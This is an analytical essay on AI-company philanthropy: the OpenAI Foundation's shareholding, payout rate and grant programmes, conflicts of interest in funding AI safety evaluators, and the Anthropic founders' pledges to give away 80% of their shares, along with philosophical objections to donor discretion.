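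At most companies, a founder who sells too many shares loses control, which is a good reason not to sell. That reason applies less to the Foundation.

Selling its shares would weaken the Foundation's position a little, however. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every common share carries one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep would take just over 90% of the votes outside its 26% stake. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, two-thirds would be enough. It would still choose the replacement, so the other shareholders could not install their own director.

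### What the Foundation has promised and paid

When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience. It gave no dates, and in January 2026 it declined to tell the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* more about the timeline.

The Foundation first gave a timeframe for its spending on 24 March 2026, when it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported this as a plan for the calendar year. The $1 billion covers jobs and community programmes as well as early spending towards the $25 billion commitment. Even if all of it counted towards that commitment, meeting it at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

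The commitment is also a fixed sum. It equals about 15% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, but if those holdings grew tenfold it would equal 1.5%, and the Foundation would have no stated plan for the rest.

On 1 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, in a story quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December it had about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. That year it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, up from the $7.6 million in grants that OpenAI listed on the nonprofit's tax return for 2024.

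A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out 5% of them:

0.05 × $167 billion = $8.35 billion a year

The grants made in 2025 came to about 0.025% of the year-end assets, or roughly one two-hundredth of the 5% payout. This comparison is unfair to the Foundation because it had owned its stake for only two months and had previously been a small charity with little to give. A private foundation would also have until the end of the following year to make each year's payout. The valuation is uncertain too, because nearly all the assets are shares that don't trade on a stock exchange. Without the rights to further shares, the 5% payout would fall to about $7 billion.

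The Foundation's giving in 2026 is a better test. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December and has paid out several hundred million dollars. That is roughly what it said in March it would do, and its giving has grown very quickly from $41 million the year before. Yet if "several hundred million" means $500 million, it has paid about 6% of what the private foundation rule would require. The stake has probably grown too, because Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September.

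None of this breaks the law, because the Foundation is a public charity. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualified as one after the restructuring. Its status affects its shareholding as well as the payout, because American law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A change of status could therefore put pressure on the Foundation to sell shares.

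### Whether to hold the shares or sell them

Taylor defended the arrangement when OpenAI announced the restructuring, arguing that the better the company does, the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more it can eventually give away. On this view, a dollar of shares sold to fund a grant in 2026 might have paid for several dollars of grants if held until 2036.

Many nonprofit leaders are unpersuaded. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, told the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with such resources. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted the arrangement with California's conversions of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, which put the money in separately governed foundations. Aguilar asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's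 desk". EyesOnOpenAI wants it to move some of its wealth into other assets in case the AI boom ends badly.

Suppose the Foundation starts with $167 billion and either keeps it all for ten years or sells shares to give away 5% at the start of each year.

| OpenAI's share price | Keeps everything | Gives 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% a year | $433 billion left, nothing given | $259 billion left, $103 billion given |
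| Falls 10% a year | $58 billion left, nothing given | $35 billion left, $46 billion given |

If the shares do well, waiting gives the Foundation $174 billion more to spend after ten years, but it means forgoing $103 billion in earlier grants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the earlier grants could have achieved. Money to detect new pathogens is worth most before an outbreak, and a clerk who loses a job to AI in 2027 needs help that year. If the shares fall, the public loses money by waiting, regardless of what the earlier grants would have achieved.

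Taylor's argument also treats the choice of when to give and the choice of what to own until then as one decision. A charity that wants to give later can sell its OpenAI shares, invest the proceeds broadly and let them grow. Growth alone is a reason to delay giving, but it is a reason to keep OpenAI shares only if they will outperform other investments by enough to justify the risk of relying on one company. The directors may believe that they will. Most of the directors are also responsible for the company, which would be unlikely to want its largest charitable shareholder to sell $8 billion of stock a year while the company was trying to raise money from the same investors.

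OpenAI's shares have one advantage over a broad portfolio, because they would probably be worth most if AI transformed the economy and many people lost their livelihoods, which is when the public would most need the money. But holding them also gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company's growth, even though its safety committee is supposed to stop dangerous releases. Not For Private Gain objected to the warrant on these grounds, since it pays out only if the shares rise tenfold in time and so rewards speed where caution might be wiser.

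Supporters sometimes compare the Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and uses its stake to fund research on a large scale. Critics quoted by the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* replied that the Danish foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. If they are right, a charity can control a company without giving slowly or sharing nearly all its directors with the company.

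OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 and said the timing was undecided, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). For now, anyone selling a large block of OpenAI shares has to find private buyers, which is a fair excuse for a low payout. After a listing, once any restrictions on early sales had expired, the Foundation could raise several billion dollars a year on the open market, and its directors would need another reason for paying out less than 5%. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until the company fully discloses the risks of being run by a charity. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers would survive the listing.

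## OpenAI's grants: who receives them and on what terms

The OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI both make grants. The Foundation's grants must serve its charitable purpose, but the company may also give for business reasons, such as finding customers or improving relations with legislators. The Foundation gives far more, but some of the company's smaller grants have more troubling terms.

### The People-First AI Fund

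The Foundation's most open programme is the People-First AI Fund, which mainly supports small American nonprofits. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, on the advice of a temporary commission of nonprofit leaders. The Foundation awarded that money in two parts and then committed another $50 million for 2026.

| | First open call | The board's own choices | Second open call |
|---|---|---|---|
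| Announced | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
| Awards | $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits | $9.5 million to six organisations | $50 million to 163 nonprofits |
| Who could apply | US public charities with budgets under $10 million, and usually above $500,000 | The board picked the recipients | Much the same, plus some organisations that pass grants on |
| Who reviewed | Outside advisers | The board | The call names no reviewers |
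| Final say | The board | The board | The board, at least on amounts |
| Terms | Unrestricted | Announced with an AI project for each recipient | Unrestricted, except for organisations that pass grants on |

An unrestricted grant can pay for anything within the recipient's charitable work, including the rent.

The first call, OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), asked for work on AI literacy, community projects or economic opportunity. Applicants did not need to have used AI before. Departments of larger institutions could not apply, nor could charities that planned to pass the money on. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), and 208 of them, about 7%, received grants averaging $195,000. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* mentions several stages of human review involving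 outside experts.

Few of the winners specialise in technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) describes one, the Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh. It received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and wanted to look into an app that would match a conductor's comments to recordings of the rehearsal. Its director had mentioned in the application that the organisation already used ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was rewarding a customer, because ChatGPT is so popular that many of the rejected applicants must have used it too.

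The six organisations that the board chose itself received almost $1.6 million each on average, eight times the average in the open call. Five of them work in health. Dollar For, for example, helps patients on low incomes get their hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure looks for new uses for existing drugs. Another, the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, is part of Boston Children's Hospital, so it could not have applied under the rules of the open call. Its project, an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, may deserve its grant, but the board did not hold its own choices to the published criteria that small charities had to meet.

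For the second open call, the Foundation changed its priorities to legal aid and similar services, the arts, and local journalism. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) says the Foundation expected to give each organisation up to 10% of the organisation's budget. The 163 winners received an average of $307,000. They include a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

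The American Journalism Project, which finances local newsrooms, also won a grant. Organisations that pass money on get stricter terms. They must show how they will select and monitor projects, and they cannot give the money to individuals. But these organisations also put some distance between OpenAI and the final recipient, so an editor funded by the American Journalism Project has less reason to wonder what OpenAI's directors think of the newspaper.

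Recipients in the second round get a single payment, and the Foundation tells them not to expect another. This removes much of the pressure that the imaginary charity director felt, since a charity with no renewal to lose can publish what it likes. Because of the 10% ceiling, few recipients would have to close if the money stopped. Past recipients still have some incentive to stay friendly, because they can apply again or seek money from the Foundation's other programmes, and a few from 2025 did win a second grant. One drawback of one-off grants is that a legal aid office can't use them to hire a permanent lawyer.

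### Could the Foundation's grants enlarge OpenAI's market?

Under its 2026 rules, the People-First AI Fund doesn't require anyone to use OpenAI's products, and a recipient could spend the whole grant on a competitor's software. An applicant's choice of AI tools doesn't affect its chances, and the Foundation offers no free accounts or credits.

Recipients are free to use no AI once they have the money, but applicants have to show a genuine interest in exploring it, and the form includes a question about how they use it or plan to. A charity that has looked at AI and decided against it would probably struggle to compete. The fund therefore encourages the use of AI in general, and OpenAI, as one of the largest sellers, would get a good share of any new business.

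OpenAI would earn little from subscriptions that result from the grants. If each of the 371 grants in the two open calls led to 20 new subscriptions at $25 a month, and OpenAI won half of them, the company would take in about $1.1 million a year, after the Foundation had given away $90.5 million. That would be a very expensive sales campaign, although the company wouldn't be paying for it. OpenAI probably gains more from the goodwill of several hundred local institutions than from anything they buy.

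The Foundation's science grants are much larger, and they do even less to increase sales. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the first $100 million came in April 2026, when the Foundation began funding work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific data that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe some of the recipients in *Public Data for Health*. OpenADMET will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and will run competitions to see whose AI models predict this best. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private.

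Open data doesn't seem to favour OpenAI, because everyone else could train models on it too. Mahajan and Trefethen's example of what public data can do is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was built by Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Under a $60 million programme for small farmers, six organisations, including the University of Chicago and the charity Precision Development, will help governments deliver forecasts of weather and crop disease, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). A farmer who gets a better rain forecast by phone is unlikely to become an OpenAI customer, so this programme also looks fairly harmless in that respect, although some of the money may support chatbots for farmers.

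The programme for cities carries a greater risk. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million scheme for nonprofits that help city governments use AI. Each grant will be between $500,000 and $2 million, so there could be 25 to 100 of them. The foundations invite proposals that use "frontier AI solutions". In the industry, "frontier" usually means the most advanced models, which only a few companies sell. A city that builds its flood warnings or benefits office around one company's model may find it expensive to switch. Cities are also much bigger customers than small nonprofits such as youth orchestras, and some of their officials will have a say in how governments regulate AI.

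Rockefeller's involvement should help, because it has no AI model to sell and has already supported projects in the field, such as a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro. Anna Makanju, who leads the scheme for the Foundation, used to be OpenAI's vice president of global impact. A promise that applicants' choice of model will not affect their chances would matter more for a city's emergency services than for a jazz archive.

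Other funders' grants, like OpenAI's, influence which technology people use. Humanity AI (2026), a $500 million initiative whose founding partners include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, opened a $10 million call in September. Among projects that depend on AI models, it favors those using open-weight or open-source models, which people can download and run themselves, so projects built on ChatGPT are at a disadvantage. Humanity AI also invites communities to challenge AI that doesn't serve them, and its executive director, Beth Goldberg, talks about a better future "with AI or without it".

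On this point the People-First AI Fund is more neutral than Humanity AI. But Humanity AI states its preference openly, so applicants know it before they apply. Most of its backers have no AI business that would profit from the preference, so for them it isn't a conflict of interest. The Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser, is a partial exception.

### Paying the people who judge OpenAI

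Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reports more than $130 million in initial grants from the Foundation's AI resilience programme for work on biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Taylor had said in March that the programme would support independent testing of AI models and stronger industry standards. Funding this work raises a different problem, because testers may have to tell the public that one of OpenAI's models is dangerous, and stricter standards could cost the company a lot of money.

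Without money from AI companies and the charities they endow, there would be much less AI safety work. But the field is small, and the same few groups often both receive industry money and judge the industry. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside its offices, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, has also received a grant from a safety fund run by an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. This doesn't show that Apollo would be lenient with OpenAI, and OpenAI's rules for the assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But even an honest assessor would find it easier to be blunt with a company if that company's industry were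 not a source of grants.

OpenAI also pays outside researchers directly. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a six-month fellowship that began in September 2026 and provides a stipend, technical support and access to the company's models. Some kinds of research require that access, which gives OpenAI influence that a purely financial donor lacks.

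OpenAI has also pledged $5 million towards paying mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) puts the whole effort at $15 million, with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, as the other partners. The source of the funding is less of a concern here because other mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, though referees have more room for judgment when they decide how original or important a result is. Whether a chatbot harms teenagers is harder still to settle, because researchers have to choose whom to study, how long to study them and what counts as harm.

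OpenAI's $2 million programme on AI and mental health has attracted the most direct criticism. The company announced it in December 2025, while facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions. According to the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, some observers welcomed the money, but others called it "grantwashing", arguing that small grants can give researchers conflicts of interest and head off independent research while the largest risks go unexamined. OpenAI did not respond to the *Chronicle*'s questions.

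The critics have a point about conflicts of interest. A psychiatrist who takes OpenAI's money will have trouble convincing anyone that ChatGPT is safe, and may worry that finding it dangerous would put the next grant at risk. Their claim that the grants would forestall independent research is weaker. Two million dollars is too little to make a whole field dependent on OpenAI, and public agencies and other charities can still fund researchers who refuse it. The company could answer most of the criticism by giving the money to an independent research funder and letting it choose the projects.

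OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) shows the risk of letting a company choose who receives its money. The programme offers €500,000 to charities and researchers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa who work on young people and AI. Most grants are between €25,000 and €100,000. A council reviews the applications, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff must both approve each award. OpenAI then uses the findings in its product work and its dealings with regulators.

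Legal approval is normal for any contract, but requiring the communications team's approval gives the people responsible for OpenAI's public image a chance to stop a grant to a researcher who might embarrass the company. Nobody has shown that they have done this, and they may only want to coordinate a press release. OpenAI could easily remove the suspicion by letting communications staff announce grants without approving them.

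### Think tanks, newsrooms and product credits

In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the projects would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. One recipient, the conservative American Enterprise Institute, is studying AI and American workers with the liberal Urban Institute. Another, the Progressive Policy Institute, is designing a new system of benefits.

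The recipients' political views vary, which makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of buying support for one party, but a company that wanted to be on good terms with whoever wins the next election would spread its money the same way. The recipients also matter more to OpenAI than one would guess from the size of the grants. Legislators considering a tax on AI companies, for example, may well ask the Tax Foundation for its opinion. I doubt that $71,000 would change a well-established institute's answer, but it might affect which questions the institute takes up.

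In September 2026 the company promised its largest recent gift to journalism, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits, to the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. The money supports engineers who work inside newsrooms for two years (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program*). The engineers can use any company's technology, and Lenfest will not fund projects whose main purpose is to replace reporters or writers.

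Credits make that freedom to choose less valuable. Suppose a newspaper wants to make its photo archive searchable, and OpenAI's model and a competitor's would do the job equally well for $40,000 a year each. Credits make OpenAI's model free, so the newspaper will probably choose it and have that money to help pay a reporter. When the credits run out two years later, the newspaper must either start paying OpenAI or rebuild its tools.

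If OpenAI's credits cost it 30 cents on the dollar, like the imaginary firm's, the $5 million in credits would cost it $1.5 million, and the whole $10 million gift would cost $6.5 million. It would cost even less if newsrooms left some credits unused. Newsrooms that want to experiment with AI can still benefit from the credits, but a newspaper that reports the gift as $10 million makes OpenAI look more generous than it is.

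The Foundation also gave money to Lenfest, one of the six organisations that the board picked in spring 2026, for a project with Axios and others to train local journalists to use AI. The Foundation and OpenAI the company were supporting closely related work at the same institute, so any measure of how much Lenfest depends on OpenAI has to include both.

### Subpoenas for critics and a grant to one of them

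While nonprofits were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several of them for internal messages about their organising and funding. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the recipients included the San Francisco Foundation and other members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition.

OpenAI was looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing it over the restructuring. Proof that Musk had secretly paid for the campaign might have helped its defence, so OpenAI had a plausible legal reason. But whatever its purpose, a subpoena can punish a small charity, which has to hire lawyers and may have to hand over private messages. Advocates called the demands intimidation. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission, found them "distressing".

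In December 2025 the Foundation nevertheless chose a member of the same coalition, PICO California, for a $450,000 grant from the People-First AI Fund. PICO is a network of religious and community groups. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the *Chronicle* that the grant had no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more.

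This is good evidence against the simplest accusation of patronage, that the Foundation pays only its friends or makes recipients promise to keep quiet. A suspicious reader could still see the grant as an attempt to soften a critic. If so, it didn't work on the coalition, which went on campaigning throughout 2026. (A nonprofit that hopes for more grants does, of course, have its own interest in asking the Foundation to give more.)

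The subpoenas and the grant may have had little to do with each other. Lawyers fighting a lawsuit and advisers reading 3,000 applications have different jobs, even if most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But a small charity deciding whether to join the coalition would have seen that OpenAI might demand its emails and might also give it several hundred thousand dollars. McKellar's experience suggests that criticism doesn't rule out a grant, but the charity couldn't judge from one case how much criticism would hurt its chances.

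### The records that would show targeting

One grant to a coalition member is weak evidence of whether politics affected the selection. If 20 members applied in 2025 and the advisers ignored their politics, a 7% success rate would be expected to produce one or two winners, with about a one in four chance of none. Six winners would suggest that the Foundation was trying to win over its critics. But nobody outside the Foundation knows how many members applied, so even a full list of winners couldn't show whether politics played a part.

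| Record | What it would help to show | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Names of winners | Which causes and places get money | Published for the People-First AI Fund |
| Size of each grant | Whether friends get more than critics of similar size | Tax returns, after a long delay |
| Names of rejected applicants | Whether critics fail more often than others | Apparently unpublished |
| Advisers' scores, and any the board overruled | Whether the directors changed the result | Apparently unpublished |
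| AI products that recipients used before and after | Whether grants bring OpenAI customers | Apparently unpublished |

American charities must list grants of more than $5,000 to domestic organisations in their tax returns, with the amounts. The Foundation's 2025 return, discussed on Slashdot, became public only in December 2026. If the next one takes as long, outsiders will not see the full list of 2026 grants until late 2027, by which time the Foundation may have committed billions more. The announcement of the board's six choices gave a total but no individual amounts.

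The PICO grant was $450,000, more than twice the average for its round. If the Foundation was already applying the ceiling it published in 2026, 10% of a grantee's budget, PICO would have needed a budget of at least $4.5 million to qualify for that amount. A much smaller budget would suggest special treatment.

A public list of rejections would embarrass some charities, and reviewers may be less candid if everyone can read their scores. The Foundation could avoid both problems by giving the full file to an independent researcher, who would publish only the results. It could also publicly disclose every time a director stepped aside because of a conflict of interest.

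The company has no similar duty to list its grants in a public tax return. To learn about its gifts to think tanks and newsrooms, outsiders depend on what OpenAI announces and what the recipients choose to disclose. A record of rejected applicants would be most useful for these grants, because the applicants also write about the company and advise the officials who regulate it.

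## The Anthropic founders' pledges to give away their shares

The largest pledge at Anthropic comes from its seven founders as individuals, whereas OpenAI's gifts come from institutions. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah founded Anthropic in 2021 and still work there. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026.

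### What the founders promised

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic damage AI may do, and that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". In its October securities filing, Anthropic worded the pledge slightly differently, as 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic" (quoted in Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

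The two versions of the pledge differ if a founder sells shares before giving. The proceeds would still be wealth but not equity in Anthropic, and the filing doesn't specify when the shares are counted. This hardly matters so far, though it would matter more after ten years of sales. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and existing owners offered fewer than 24 million in total when Anthropic (2026) priced the IPO. Even if all of those came from the founders, they kept more than 98% of their shares.

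*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the recipients, amounts and timing undecided. The founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. They have therefore fixed the size of the gift but none of the five decisions that a pledge involves, and nobody outside can overrule them. Lawyers write securities filings defensively because investors can sue over a promise that turns out to be false, so the word "revocable" is not a sign that the founders mean to back out.

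The pledge in the filing also leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the start and is often called a co-founder. He is not in the group that controls the founders' votes.

### Giving away the shares and keeping the vote

Anthropic's founders can give away their shares and stay in charge, because their control does not depend on how many they own. Normally, a founder who gives away most of a company also gives away most of the votes. Andrew Carnegie did most of his giving after he sold his steel business in 1901.

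The founders' voting control comes from a single Class F share, owned by a limited-liability company that the seven of them set up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and no claim on profits. According to Sataua, a founder keeps a say in how that vote is cast as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the IPO. A founder who gave away 80% of those shares would still hold ten times the minimum.

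Dario Amodei has also given away some shares that he still votes by proxy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name sit in donor-advised funds. At the IPO price they were worth about $380 million, roughly 2% of his holding.

Like the OpenAI Foundation's special shares, this arrangement removes one reason to give slowly. But charities will be taking money from people who still run the company. A research group that accepts a founder's money in 2028, for example, may also be testing the company's latest model. Carnegie, by contrast, no longer owned steelworks when he was paying for town libraries in 1905.

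The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to decide the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

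The Trust's powers over who runs the company give it no say over the founders' gifts, because the shares are the founders' own property. The Trust has some indirect influence over the company's separate Public Benefit Fund because it elects most of Anthropic's board, which may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund's ban on political giving covers only the fund's own shares, so it does not bind the founders.

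### Employees' shares and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its equity donation programme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three if they have been there a long time and one if they are newer. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, when the stock traded near $95. At the IPO price of $83 the figures look like this:

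| Source of the gift | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company, by a process it has not yet published |
| Company match | $46 billion | Each employee, if it works like most matching schemes |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Each employee |

Anthropic has around 5,300 employees, so about 2,650 people would direct $66 billion, an average of $25 million each. The amounts would vary widely, since early employees own far more than recent ones. The match is still unusual because, if it follows employees' choices, Anthropic will have given up control over tens of billions of dollars, and no single employee will control much of it.

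Much of this money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities that specialise in running them. The donor gives shares to the charity, takes the tax deduction straight away, and recommends grants later. The charity legally owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, though it seldom does. Unlike private foundations, these accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so a donor can wait decades before recommending any grants.

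Donor-advised funds are also harder to monitor, because a charity that runs such funds reports its grants but not which donor recommended each one. An outsider could not tell from the tax returns whether a founder's gifts favoured groups friendly to Anthropic.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes two people who disagree about how long donors will wait. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, one of Anthropic's partners, expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations and says they are already giving. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may feel unusual urgency, but finds that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". Soskis has a longer record to draw on, while Nash has a commercial interest in donor-advised funds.

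In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits through 2027. The founders could just as easily set a deadline for their own accounts.

### What one founder's pledge could pay out

Lichtenberg's figures from the filing give Kaplan 242,351,170 shares, close to the average for the seven. At the IPO price, the pledge comes to:

242,351,170 × 0.80 × $83 ≈ $16.1 billion

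This slightly overstates the value, because the share count includes about 2 million options that Kaplan would have to pay to exercise. The value also changes quickly. It was $17 billion three trading days after the IPO, and would have been $11.4 billion at the price investors paid in the spring.

Suppose the founder puts all the pledged shares into a charitable vehicle, the share price stays flat, and the vehicle gives charities a fixed percentage of its remaining balance each year.

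| Paid out each year | Reaches charities in five years | Still waiting | The same rate for all seven founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in a private foundation | $3.6 billion | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |
| 20% | $10.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $75 billion |

The founder has given away the full $16.1 billion in both rows, at least for tax purposes. The same would be true of a founder who moved everything into a donor-advised fund and recommended no grants. At 20%, one founder would give more in five years than Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker funded by a Facebook fortune, has directed since 2014.

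The five years will not start immediately because the founders agreed to a lockup, a temporary limit on transferring shares. It lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026, though some of their shares could be released around May. Most employees also have to wait until the spring.

### What the money may do to small fields

Charities spent much of 2026 preparing for the donations. GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to poor households, lined up a larger supply of mobile phones because people need one to receive the payments. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. But Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending such sums well is hard.

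Efforts to reduce global poverty could use a great deal of money. One founder's pledge would be enough to give $1,000 to each of 16 million households. AI safety research is a much smaller field. If a founder gave at the faster rate and sent a tenth of the money to AI safety, the field would get about $320 million in the first year, over 60 times what the AI companies' joint safety fund gave its 11 grantees.

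Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff to nonprofits that employ outside evaluators would create the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's grants to safety testers. These nonprofits are natural recipients, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let such evaluators work inside the company. A founder like Kaplan would still own about $4 billion of Anthropic stock after giving away 80%, and a damaging report could lower its value.

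Turning to Coefficient Giving, the established funder of AI safety, only partly solves the problem. Dustin Moskovitz, who created it with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple sensibly moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, sees plenty of room for other funders and doesn't expect his organisation to dominate.

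Effective altruists try to send donations wherever they do the most good. One of their main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says the movement learned from this not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A group with 50 donors at Anthropic can criticize one of them and still ask the others for money. But having 50 donors gives it little financial protection, because their fortunes all depend on the same share price, which fell 8.5% on the stock's second day of trading.

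However, many of these donors may want harsh evaluators. Someone who joined Anthropic because they feared dangerous AI has a reason to pay people to look for it and probably knows better than most foundations which researchers are good. The donors could also let an independent funder choose the evaluators, as OpenAI could for its mental health grants.

### Whether the founders have a right to choose

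Some philosophers have objections beyond conflicts of interest. Chiara Cordelli, in "Reparative Justice and the Moral Limits of Discretionary Philanthropy" (2016), argues that rich people often have no right to choose where their donations go. She starts from the idea that people are entitled only to what they would own under fair institutions. Where taxes and public services leave the poor with less than their due, she argues, some of what the rich hold belongs to others. Giving it back repairs an injustice, so the rich don't get to choose who receives it.

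Amodei accepts part of this when he writes of an obligation, but an obligation can leave room for choice. Kant thought that people must help others but may largely decide for themselves whom to help and how much, and Amodei's essay broadly fits that view. Cordelli's argument leaves donors less choice, because she holds that the money was never fully theirs.

Her argument is hard to apply because the creditors are hard to identify. An AI fortune might be owed to writers whose work trained the models, clerks who lose their jobs, taxpayers who funded decades of computer science, or the world's poorest people. A founder who judges which group has the best claim is using discretion again. The founder could avoid this by giving the money to the US Treasury, which accepts gifts, but $16.1 billion would cover less than a day of federal spending, and Congress might not spend it on any of those groups.

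Cordelli's argument still rules out some recipients, such as a founder's old university or favourite museum, even if it is unclear who the creditors are. If her premises are right, the founders should choose only among people with a plausible claim to the money, which would leave them far less freedom than their pledges do.

### Power over other people's affairs

In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich worries about the power of big donors. A politician who spends public money badly can lose an election, and a company that sells bad products can lose customers. A big donor who funds a bad school reform faces neither risk, and the tax system subsidises the donor's choice. Because the founders' shares cost them very little, a founder who sold $16.1 billion of them would owe about $3.8 billion in federal tax on the gain. A founder who gives them to charity owes nothing on the gain and can also claim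 a deduction. The public is therefore paying for part of a gift it has no say in, although the Treasury might never have collected the $3.8 billion, since the gain also escapes income tax if the owner holds the shares until death.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), adds that a gift can wrong people even when it does them good, because it can put the donor in charge of decisions that the recipients should make together or for themselves. Suppose a founder offers a county of 200,000 people $500 million to retrain workers if it uses a curriculum the founder likes. County officials could refuse, but few would dare. A $50,000 offer with the same condition would be easy to turn down, so her objection gets stronger as gifts grow. It is weakest against unconditional cash, which lets recipients decide what they need.

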